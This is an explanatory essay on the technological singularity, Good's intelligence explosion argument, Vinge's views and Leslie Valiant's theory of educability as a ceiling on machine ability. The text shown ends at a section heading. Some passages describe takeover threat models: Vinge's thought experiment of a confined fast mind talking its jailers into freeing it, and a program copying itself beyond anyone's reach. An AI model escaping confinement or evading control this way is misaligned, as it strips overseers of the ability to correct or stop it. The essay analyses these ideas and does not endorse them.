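# Would a technological singularity leave humanity powerless? The argument that machine ability levels off at human educability

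## The technological singularity and the fear of human powerlessness

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machines drive progress so fast or so far that people can no longer foresee or direct it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea, which is about seventy years old. It usually comes with the fear that people who build machines smarter than themselves will have no say in their own future.

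Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard University, thinks that this fear is misplaced. Valiant argues that humans are set apart by "educability", a precisely described capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, and that machines can come to share this capacity without going fundamentally beyond it.

The question has become practical. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it ran none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The economist Michael Roberts (2026), in *AI*, cites a warning in the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report 2026 about scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain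 it.

### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, is the first person known to have applied the word to human history, and the evidence is a single sentence in a memorial article. In *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in this account, which falls between von Neumann's worry that later generations might lose interest in abstract science and a description of his sense of humour.

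Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do. Turing supposed that people might still keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled".

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described an "explosion" that would begin once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. He said it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

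The famous version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens by claiming that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early. Good also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems of 2026 do run on artificial neural networks.

### Good's argument, with its condition

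The argument takes up one paragraph of the 1965 paper. In steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
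5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make,
6. but only if it proves "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it.

Good also predicted that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The prediction was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it.

The argument is hard to dispute up to the third step, since the conclusion follows almost from the definition. But the explosion also requires a machine that can design something better than itself, and a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, then that machine, being a better designer than people, can design one better than itself.

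Each round must also yield enough to keep the process going. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction in an essay that MIRI (2007) published. Each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement starts a series of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of ten, and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Good assumes the average is above one when he writes "unquestionably", but his paragraph contains no argument for that.

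Chalmers and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both end their quotations of Good's paragraph just before the condition in the last step, that the machine be docile. The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers nearly always drop this condition, along with the opening sentence about survival. Leaving out those two sentences makes Good seem to be making a prediction about technology. The full paper is closer to a gamble, because Good thought humanity needed the machine but could enjoy it only if it was docile.

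Good's condition that the machine be docile affects whether people can still benefit from the intelligence explosion, not whether it happens. Good also expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work this out for themselves. This is uncomfortable because people can trust the instructions only if they already have a machine that gives honest ones, which is much of what they wanted the instructions for.

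### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity", which Good never used, to machines that outthink people in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Chalmers traces this usage to an opinion article Vinge wrote in 1983. In the 1993 essay, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract of a fuller text of the essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), adds that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

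Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world over generations. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this faster still would have the same kind of advantage over humans, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded". Such minds might come from AI, but Vinge also considered large computer networks together with their users, close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

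Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about whether humans could control an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He argued that laws would not prevent its creation, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids the work only lets someone else build the machine first. He also had little confidence in rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

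Vinge described what would happen if he were wrong. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most engineers supposed, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in machine intelligence. Vinge thought that people would probably remember this period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

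### What the terms mean

"Singularity" has taken on several meanings since then, which Yudkowsky's essay sorts into three schools. One, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when inventions will arrive. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart. Good's school concerns the feedback process. The three conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's curves to 2099 produces the kind of forecast that Vinge's followers call impossible.

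The term also has a literal sense, which Chalmers calls very strict. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are machines that run on the faster computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at the end of which speed is infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but allows speeds far above the human one.

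Used loosely, "singularity" can mean little more than very fast change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October 2026 that the singularity had begun. His speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), quotes Vinge but cites AI's recent work in mathematics, biology and robotics as evidence. Vinge had written that without superhuman intellect there would be only "a glut of technical riches". A reader could accept all of Clark's evidence and still doubt that the singularity Vinge described has arrived.

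Most of these uses fit the broad definition given at the outset, a point after which machine-driven progress is too fast or too advanced for people to foresee or direct. An *intelligence explosion* is narrower. It is the feedback process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. Von Neumann's remark described a singularity without this process. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a singularity. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Feedback through chip production has the longest delays because it requires new factories. If each cycle took a decade, people would have ample time to watch and object.

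*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers sets the bar at a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion if human engineers kept improving AI by ordinary means. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, Yudkowsky has come to think that this might happen before machines start to improve themselves.

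*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. It does not require superintelligence, since a program of quite modest ability could cause it by copying itself onto so many computers that nobody could find them all. Turing described the opposite case, in which a machine outthinks people but they can still switch it off.

*Powerlessness* is a wider and lasting condition in which people cannot shape their own future, whether machines seized control or people slowly gave it away. If engineers lost control of a system for a week and then recovered it, that would be a serious accident but not powerlessness. People could also be powerless while every machine obeyed orders and every off switch worked, because machines had run the farms, banks and courts for so long that nobody dared to switch them off. The best future Vinge imagined for unaltered humans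 was close to this. They would be treated kindly and might appear to be "masters of godlike slaves".

### How far machines can go, and who stays in control

How far machine ability can rise is a separate question from who stays in control at a given level of ability. In his paragraph, Good moves from the first to the second in half a sentence, and much later writing does the same. An answer to one leaves the other open, so there are four positions to consider, and each matches a known view.

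| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine ability stops near the human level** | Valiant: machines share human educability and do not take over | Vinge's fast prisoner: a human-like mind that escapes through speed alone |
| **No such limit** | Drexler: people confine superhuman machines and inspect their results | Vinge: superhuman machines are nobody's tool |

According to Vinge, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, agreed with him that superhuman machines were coming. Drexler proposed confining them so that people could examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your home, with only a narrow channel to the outside, by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Each hour for them would be 114 years for you, and Vinge argued that in that time you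 would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that would also set you free.

The prisoner in this story is no wiser than a person, so the example belongs in the top row of the table and matters to anyone who takes comfort in a human-level limit. That placement is open to challenge, because it depends on whether speed counts as part of ability. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman", and a person who can live a century in an hour is not at the human level in every sense. Chalmers, however, does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Vinge also doubted that speed alone could achieve everything, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

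Valiant's position therefore needs separate support for two claims. The first is that machine ability has a ceiling near the human one. The second is that people would remain in charge of machines at that ceiling, which may be fast, numerous and easy to copy. A proof that no machine can learn what a person could not would leave the second claim unsupported, because a machine like Vinge's prisoner could still think faster than people.

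## Educability: Valiant's account of what humans can do

Whether machine ability has a ceiling near the human one depends on what the human ability is. In his book *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), Valiant proposes that educability is what allowed humans to build civilisation. A short paper from December of the same year, *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024), describes how one educable being can differ from another.

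### Why Valiant avoids the word "intelligence"

Valiant objects to the word "intelligence" because nobody can say what behaviour it describes. In a 2024 podcast interview, Remarkable People's *Leslie Valiant*, he pointed to the SAT, the test many American students take for college entry. The A once stood for "aptitude", later for "assessment", and now officially stands for nothing. He also mentioned a report in which 24 experts on intelligence were asked to define it and all gave somewhat different answers.

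The scientific use of the word "intelligence" goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a single underlying ability. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541*, Valiant calls the result "a purely statistical notion", because no one can learn from a correlation how to recognise an intelligent person, let alone build an intelligent machine.

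This is a little unfair to Spearman. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich quotes Richard Haier, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who calls the correlation the most replicated finding in psychology. A quantity can be real before anyone defines it well. For example, people used thermometers long before they knew what heat was. Valiant's argument about engineering is stronger. He thinks that "intelligence" gave AI researchers no definite goal, and that they made progress once they adopted the narrower goal of learning from examples, which had a clear test of success.

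Gurevich also asked Valiant about the AI researcher François Chollet's rival definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Valiant replied that a model has to "articulate what important phenomenon it captures", and said his own is meant to capture the extra cognitive capabilities of humans. It isn't obvious that Chollet's definition fails this test, since teachers see some people pick up new skills faster than others.

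### Scalable and robust models

Valiant wants a behavioural definition, one that states what a system must achieve but not how. He adds two further requirements.

The model must be *scalable*, which means that it specifies exactly what goes in and what must come out, and that some method can meet this specification in polynomial time. The number of steps in such a method grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For 100 items, 100³ steps is a million, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. Since a brain handles enormous amounts of information, Valiant excludes any account of thinking that can't be carried out in polynomial time.

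The model should also be *robust*, meaning that other reasonable definitions of the same thing turn out to be equivalent. The standard example is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of mechanical calculation. Other mathematicians produced definitions that looked quite different, but none allowed anything more to be computed. This gives some confidence that Turing had found a real phenomenon rather than an artefact of his own definition.

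Researchers have also shown that many variants of Valiant's model of learning from examples are equivalent to one another. Valiant is more cautious about educability as a whole. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast that his book tries to suggest that the educability model has some of this robustness to changes in definition.

### The three pillars

Educability combines three abilities, which Valiant calls pillars, and each has its own formal model:

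1. Learning from examples, for which the model is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning.
2. Being taught explicitly, for which the model is universal Turing computation.
3. Chaining together what one has learned in both ways and applying it, for which the model is Robust Logic.

For all of the pillars, the system needs a *Mind's Eye*, a working memory that can represent several objects and the relations between them, and it must be able to use symbolic names freely. Valiant compares the pillars to Newton's three laws of motion, which are each simple but together describe a far richer system than any one does alone.

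### Learning from examples

A child who has seen enough chairs can recognise a chair she has never seen before. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what justifies this step from old cases to new ones. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant defined what it means to generalise in this way successfully with a practical amount of computation.

Schapire and Cofer (2018) give the modern definition of PAC learning in *COS 511*, for students at Princeton. An unknown rule *c*, from some class of rules *C*, gives the right label for every example. Examples are drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution *D*. An algorithm PAC-learns *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, every *D*, and every ε and δ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from *D*. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in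 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The learning is efficient if the running time also grows only polynomially, which Valiant's 1984 definition already required.

"Approximately" refers to ε, the small error a learner may make, and "probably" refers to δ, the small chance that its examples were so unrepresentative that it is badly wrong.

How many examples are enough? Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate rules, and finds one that fits all *m* examples it has seen. Then it is enough that

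m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new examples.
2. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
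4. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for *m*, gives the bound.

Take someone who is learning to recognise lilies from 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the flower has six petals or whether the stem has thorns. The candidate rules are conjunctions, for example "six petals and no thorns". Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ candidates, about 3.5 billion. The learner wants to be wrong about at most one flower in 20 (ε = 0.05), with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). Then

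m ≥ 20 × (20 ln 3 + ln 100) ≈ 20 × (21.97 + 4.61) ≈ 531.5,

so 532 flowers are enough to choose among 3.5 billion rules. The number is so small because only the logarithm of |H| enters the bound. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, works the same case for other sizes: 312 examples for 10 attributes and 2,290 for 100.

Finding a rule that fits is also easy here. The learner starts with a rule that includes every attribute and its opposite. For each real lily, the learner strikes out everything the lily doesn't satisfy, and what remains at the end is the rule.

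Some rules are harder to learn. Suppose the rule may offer three alternatives, each of them a conjunction ("six petals and no thorns, or white and scented, or …"). The learner still needs only a modest number of examples. But according to the UW-Madison slides, finding a rule of this form that fits them is as hard as a problem about colouring maps and networks with three colours, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The learner can avoid this difficulty if it is allowed to express its answer in a different form. Other rules may be hard to learn in any form. Valiant noted in 1984 that a good cipher is a rule that an eavesdropper can't learn even from a great many examples, so if good ciphers exist, some rules are easy to follow but practically impossible to learn from examples.

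The guarantee has two limits. It holds only when new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so someone who learned on garden lilies has no guarantee in a rainforest. It also applies only to average performance. On Mindscape, Valiant warned that the guarantee for any single case is very weak, which is a reason for care wherever one mistake could be disastrous.

### Being taught

The second pillar is the ability to take in an explicit description, such as a recipe, a formula or a computer program, and later carry it out. Turing showed that a single machine can do whatever any other machine of its class can do, given a description of that machine, the data, and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call this property *universality*.

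Instruction saves a great deal of effort. A botanist could state the lily rule in one sentence, and the pupil would not have to study 532 flowers to learn it. Valiant's usual example is a lecture course on quantum mechanics. After thirty lectures, students can use the results of experiments they never did.

The two ways of learning also depend on each other. Valiant argued in the 1984 paper that if only fairly simple rules can be learned from examples, a teacher has to build complicated concepts from simple ones, naming the intermediate steps and ordering them as a programmer would. This is why educability requires the free use of names. An educable system can attach any new name to a concept, then either learn the concept from examples labelled with that name or memorise a rule for it. Once a pupil knows the word "tusk", a teacher can explain that an elephant is an animal with tusks.

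### Chaining in the Mind's Eye

The Mind's Eye holds a *scene* made up of tokens, which stand for objects, and attributes, which describe one token ("green", "dog") or relate several ("inside"). When a rule fits the scene, the system updates the scene, usually by adding an attribute, and another rule may then fit. The Mind's Eye has room for only a fixed number of tokens, which Valiant loosely compares to the seven or so things a person can keep in mind at once.

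For example, a friend might bring flowers to a house with a cat and leave them on the kitchen table. The scene has three tokens, for the flowers, the cat and the table, with the relation "on" between the flowers and the table.

1. From the many flowers she has seen, the owner recognises these as lilies. The scene gains the attribute "lily".
2. From long experience of ruined houseplants, she has learned that the cat chews any plant left on that table. The scene gains the relation "chews" between the cat and the flowers.
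3. Years ago, a leaflet at the vet's told her that lilies are poisonous to cats. Applying this taught rule to the updated scene adds "poisoned" to the cat.

She moves the flowers, although she has never seen a poisoned cat and the leaflet did not mention her table. She needed both her own experience and the leaflet. Her reasoning fits a phrase from Valiant's book, quoted by the journalist Joshua Rothman in *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?* (2024), that people "combine pieces of knowledge gained years apart".

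Ordinary logic could do this too, but Valiant thinks it is too brittle. In *Robust logics* (2000), he explains that a large system of hand-written rules breaks down because nobody can guarantee that every term means the same thing throughout. He proposes a logic in which every rule can be learned, so the system can adjust its rules to fit the world and, approximately, one another.

Robust Logic rules also differ in form from ordinary "if … then" statements. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example that if Bob insults Joe, and Sue likes Joe, then Sue takes revenge on Bob. As an ordinary "if … then" statement, this could be true even if it covered only a small share of all acts of revenge. A Robust Logic rule has to be roughly right about both when revenge happens and when it doesn't, so one side of the rule has to include all the common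 causes of revenge.

In return, Valiant gets a guarantee for chains of rules. If two rules are each right in 90% of cases, a conclusion that uses both is right in at least 80%, because their errors together cover at most 20% of cases. This assumes that the scenes that arise partway through a chain are like those from which the system learned its rules.

The guarantee weakens quickly as chains grow. Chaining five rules that are each 90% accurate guarantees only 50% accuracy, and chaining ten guarantees nothing, although the true accuracy may be much better. Ten rules at 99% would guarantee 90%. But cutting the permitted error from 5% to 1% in the lily example raises the number of flowers needed from 532 to 2,658, so reliable reasoning over long chains requires many examples for each learned rule. These figures cover only the learned rules, and the owner has the rule about lilies poisoning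 cats from her vet rather than from a sample of poisoned cats.

In 2024 Valiant judged that AI systems essentially realised only the first pillar. That judgement needs updating, and his 2026 paper partly updates it. He notes that most large language models can now answer whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, although nobody trains them on that topic. He presumes that they chain together separately learned rules, as people do. He also counts the step-by-step "thinking" of current models as chaining done directly on text. His remaining objection is that no known argument guarantees that such chains are sound, which concerns reliability more than whether the models have the ability.

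### Parameters, and why no single scale ranks educated minds

All ordinary computers have the same power in Turing's sense, but they differ in memory and clock speed, which matter a great deal to users. Educable systems differ in many more ways. Valiant calls these open choices *parameters*. Some are obvious, such as the learning algorithm, the training examples and the teaching materials. He discusses five others at length.

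| Parameter | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| Belief choice | Which sources to trust, and how far a new belief must agree with old ones |
| Belief verification | How to check a belief against the world |
| Teaching to reason | Which methods of reasoning to teach |
| Management rules for the Mind's Eye | Which objects to keep in working memory and which to drop |
| New concept formation | Which combinations of known attributes to treat as new concepts |

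Evolution has settled some of these for humans, and upbringing and schooling settle others. A designer of machines gets to choose them all.

Valiant thinks "reasoning" is nearly as ill-defined as "intelligence", though many people think of reason as the core of intelligence. His model has only a general mechanism for chaining, and particular methods of reasoning, such as long multiplication or calculating with probabilities, are rules that run on it. Some methods are inborn, and people learn others from experience or from teachers. On this view, the Age of Reason came about because a few scientists adopted particular methods of argument that worked well in physics and other people then learned them, not because people became better at reasoning in general.

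A typical choice for a system is which new concepts to create. It can create a concept by joining two that it already has, but joining every pair would take too much computation. It could keep the pairs that occur together unusually often, those that are very surprising, or every pair that it has met at least three times. The last option would let it learn more about the world but require more computation, and none of the three is best for every purpose.

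Valiant bases his case against a single scale on this. A trusting pupil does well among honest teachers and badly among swindlers, and a suspicious pupil does the reverse. If the best policy for even this one parameter depends on the surroundings, no ranking of minds can hold everywhere. Two people who differed only in their teaching materials would end up with different abilities, and Valiant holds that no single metric could meaningfully compare them.

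This is a convincing argument against treating IQ as the measure of a mind, but it doesn't rule out one mind being ahead of another on every dimension that matters. A computer's memory and clock speed are separate design choices with no ideal ratio between them, yet a new laptop still beats one from 1995 at practically everything. Spearman's correlation also suggests that, among humans, the dimensions along which minds differ are not independent.

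### Taking in more than one can check

The three pillars give an educable being no way to tell whether what it has been taught is true. Valiant said on Mindscape that he had not fully appreciated this before he worked out the model, and it has become one of his main themes. A student of quantum mechanics can't repeat all the experiments, and someone who hears about an event on the other side of the world can't go and look.

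In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, Valiant offers an evolutionary explanation for our vulnerability to false claims. When our ancestors learned to find food and shelter, nobody was trying to mislead them about what food and shelter were, so being trusting helped them. Today many people make a living by influencing what others believe. But Valiant doesn't think the weakness is just an accident of evolution, because there are some claims nobody can check directly. For example, nobody can go back several centuries to see whether a battle took place.

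A person can check a new belief by comparing it with remembered cases, combining it with other beliefs to look for a contradiction, or doing an experiment. All of these take time, and most people instead decide whom to believe. Valiant draws on psychology to show how they decide. In one kind of experiment, two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Up to the age of three, children side with the adult they know better, even if that adult has got names wrong before. By five, they prefer a stranger with a better record. Adults do not always judge so well. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most people kept giving what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks because the experimenter told them to.

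The pillar of educability that makes culture possible, our ability to learn from what others teach us, also leaves us vulnerable to being fooled. Someone who believed only what she had checked for herself would be very hard to fool, but she would know almost nothing. An educable machine would face the same tradeoff. Valiant thinks fears of a machine takeover are misplaced, but he still warns that it would be easy to teach such a machine to do things that nobody should want.

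### Is educability unique to humans?

Valiant presents human uniqueness as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it. When the host of Remarkable People asked how educability varies with age or between groups, Valiant answered that there had been no studies and that someone would first have to develop a test. His rough idea is a test that might last an hour or a whole semester and would measure only what people learned during that time. The questions would have to cover material so obscure or artificial that nobody could have seen it before. Such a test would closely resemble a measure of how efficiently people acquire new skills, which is Chollet's definition of intelligence.

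Animals also learn from experience, and in *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?* (2024) Valiant says that even the simplest animals can chain together what they have learned. Some also learn from each other. He describes chimpanzees that escaped from a zoo enclosure by using a fallen tree to get over the wall, after watching one of them work out how. On Mindscape, Carroll suggested that explicit instruction might be what sets humans apart, since nobody can tell a dog how to do a new trick. Valiant thinks this goes too far, because people have taught apes to carry out complicated tasks by showing them the steps. He thinks humans are unique in "the integration of these three things", namely learning from experience, chaining together what they have learned, and being taught.

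This reply protects the theory from most of the animal evidence, because an animal with one or two of the abilities no longer counts against it. But without a test, it is hard to say how anyone would recognize "integration" in a chimpanzee. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. Valiant guesses that the capacity is at least 300,000 years old and may be older than our species. He thinks it took so long to show results because people had to accumulate a lot of knowledge before sharing it became very useful. That is plausible, but it means the long gap before farming and writing is not evidence against him, and their eventual appearance also fits many other theories.

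The critic Walter Cummins raises a different concern in a review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, arguing that the three pillars suit practical problem-solving better than the study of ideas. A student can learn the theories in Plato's *Republic* from a teacher, but it is unclear what applying them would mean. Valiant's answer is that people can follow a film and work out what must happen next, whether it is fact or fiction, which he counts as chaining. A student who asks what else would be true in Plato's city is doing the same thing. This doesn't resolve Cummins's larger point, though, because the student can't test by experiment whether Plato was right.

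Valiant's concession about apes may matter more than either objection. He holds that other animals have at least traces of each pillar, and he says of explicit instruction only that humans are "certainly much better at this". If he is right, the difference between humans and apes is partly one of degree.

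## Valiant's argument that educable machines would not overpower people

Valiant doesn't expect machines to surpass humans as humans surpassed apes, though they could if the difference between apes and humans is one of degree. *Artificial Educability*, the eleventh chapter of his book *The Importance of Being Educable*, ends with a few pages headed "No Technological Singularity". He also argued against a machine takeover in two interviews the year the book came out.

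On Mindscape, Carroll asked Valiant whether he worried that AI would get out of control. Valiant replied that he did not share the most extreme fears of a singularity, because the arguments for one usually rest on "some sort of mysticism". He said people imagine that machines will become superintelligent in a way nobody understands and then take over. He expects machines to improve in ways people do understand, and he named learning, reasoning and taking in human theories, which are the three pillars of educability.

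### What Valiant concedes

Valiant expects machines to do much of what people do now. He told Carroll that life would become more like a mixed economy, in which machines do some things and people do others, and that people shouldn't be upset by this. Valiant (2014) devoted a section of an earlier book, *Probably Approximately Correct*, to the question "Need We Fear Artificial Intelligence?". In a passage from that book, which a blogger reproduced in On Memetics' *Memes and the "machines only do what you tell them to" fallacy* (2015), he supposes that machine intelligence might become "superior to ours in a wide range of measures".

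Valiant also thinks AI is dangerous. On Remarkable People, the host Guy Kawasaki asked him whether mankind or AI was the greater threat to human survival. He answered "Mankind", but added that misuse and accidents were obvious dangers, as they are with chemistry or nuclear weapons.

Making machines educable would add another danger, because someone has to decide what to teach them. Educability is a morally neutral cognitive capacity, so an educable machine could take in evil beliefs as readily as good ones. The same is true of humans. According to Cummins, Valiant points to how highly educated Germany was when it started the Second World War. Even well-meaning teachers of machines would struggle, since, as Valiant told Kawasaki, nobody knows the best way to educate humans either.

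What he denies is therefore quite narrow. He doesn't think that machines will take control unless people let them.

### The argument in six steps

| Step | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The capacity that let humans build civilisation is educability. | Valiant's main thesis | A limit |
| 2. Machines can do whatever humans can do, so they can be educable. | Valiant, following Turing | A limit |
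| 3. Educability is robust: other reasonable attempts to define such a capacity arrive at the same one. | Valiant, tentatively and for another purpose | A limit |
| 4. So as machines improve, they approach educability and not some mysterious capacity beyond it. | The forecast is Valiant's; the inference from step 3 is a reconstruction | A limit |
| 5. People understand the processes that machines use, because people use the same ones. | Valiant, in the interviews | Human control |
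| 6. Machines get control only if people hand it over. | Valiant, in the interviews | Human control |

Valiant raised robustness, the third step, with Carroll to justify calling his work science even though he makes claims about humans without doing experiments on them. He didn't connect it with the singularity in either interview, but the argument needs something like it, because nothing in the first two steps would stop a designer from finding a capacity better than the human one.

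The last two steps don't depend on the first four. Someone can think that machines will far surpass people and still hold that machines can't have control unless people hand it over. It is also possible to accept a limit near the human level but doubt that people understand what machines are doing.

### Four steps towards a limit

Many arguments for superintelligence extrapolate from the differences in intelligence between animals and humans. Vinge compared the gap between humans and superhuman machines to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and Chalmers based his standard for superintelligence on the gap between a mouse and a human. If minds lie along a single scale, the human position on it isn't special, and machines could keep improving beyond it.

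Valiant replaces the scale with a specific combination of abilities, which our ancestors had acquired long before farming or writing. He told Carroll that, as far as anyone can tell, no new mutation has spread through all of humanity for tens of thousands of years. If so, people with much the same inborn capacity first made stone tools and later learned quantum mechanics, and the difference was the knowledge they had to teach one another. Since this capacity has already taken people so far, it has no obvious limit. On this view, our ancestors went from ape to human by gaining an open-ended ability, and there need not be another step like it.

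This is the most attractive part of the argument, but it concerns only what was enough to produce civilisation. Even if educability explains everything humans have achieved, a more powerful capacity that no animal on Earth evolved might still be possible. Valiant also called educability a candidate explanation and said that nobody yet knows how useful the model will be.

For the second step, Valiant appeals to Turing, who he says had good scientific reasons for thinking that machines can do whatever humans do. Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016) reports that Valiant considers the phrase "machine learning" redundant, because a toddler fumbling with a ball and a network sorting photographs of cats are both learning. In his view, ignorance about ourselves held AI back for so long, because engineers couldn't reproduce a human ability until somebody had worked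 out what it was.

Strictly, Turing's thesis covers only what a person can calculate by following rules. Extending it to everything people do requires assuming that the brain's work is also a kind of computation, which some philosophers reject. If they are right, machines would fall short of the human level, so their objection doesn't undermine the claim that machine ability has a limit.

A more serious difficulty is that the premise is only that machines can do what humans can do, while a limit on machines requires the reverse, that humans can do what machines can do. In one sense they can, because a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand. But at one step a second, a program of a trillion steps would take her more than 31,000 years. Valiant began his career in computational complexity theory, a field that exists because it matters how long a computation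 takes.

The third step would complete the argument. Every serious attempt to define mechanical calculation ended up at Turing's definition. If every serious attempt to define a general capacity for acquiring and applying knowledge likewise ended up at educability, a designer who tried to build something beyond educability would keep building educable machines instead.

Mathematicians established this for Turing machines by taking two definitions that looked different and showing how a machine of either kind could simulate the other. *The Parameters of Educability* cites equivalence results for Turing machines and for PAC learning, but none for educability. Valiant told Carroll only that anyone who tried to express similar ideas tomorrow would probably get a similar model.

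Even a proof of equivalence would not establish a limit. A finite automaton is a much simpler kind of machine, with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Computer scientists can define what it does using machines that always have exactly one next move, machines that are allowed to guess, or written patterns like those in a text search. All three definitions cover exactly the same tasks, which makes the notion extremely robust. Yet no finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in every formula, however long, while a machine with a little expandable memory can do so easily.

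So the robustness of a definition does not rule out a stronger one. People believe that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine because nobody has found a way to build one in ninety years, not because the definition is robust. Valiant published his book on educability in 2024, so there has been little time for a comparable search for something stronger than educability.

The fourth step is a forecast that has partly come true. In 2024 Valiant expected future AI systems to contain many learned parts and a way to chain their conclusions together. Models have since moved in that direction, as he acknowledged in his 2026 paper on reasoning. But he also told Carroll that reasoning would probably come first in limited domains, because reasoning about everything a language model can discuss would take too much computation. He was too pessimistic on this point, since general-purpose models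 now reason step by step about almost any topic.

Machines that acquire the human pillars one after another need not end up with a human mixture of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Like Valiant, they reject a single scale of intelligence, so his complaints about the word "intelligence" do not rebut their argument. Such a machine might have all three pillars and fail at tasks that a child finds easy, yet be far better than any human at finding flaws in software.

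One of Valiant's own remarks also counts against this step. He told Kawasaki that when a system trains on billions of examples, a number nobody had studied before, the phenomena are "almost different in kind". He was explaining why language models seem to do more than predict the next syllable, and warning people not to be too impressed. But if more examples alone can produce something that looks like a new kind of ability, then a machine could learn by the same process as people and still end up with very different abilities.

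These doubts all concern the limit on machine ability. If they are right, machine ability may go far beyond ours, but they do not settle who would control the machines.

### Understanding how machines work

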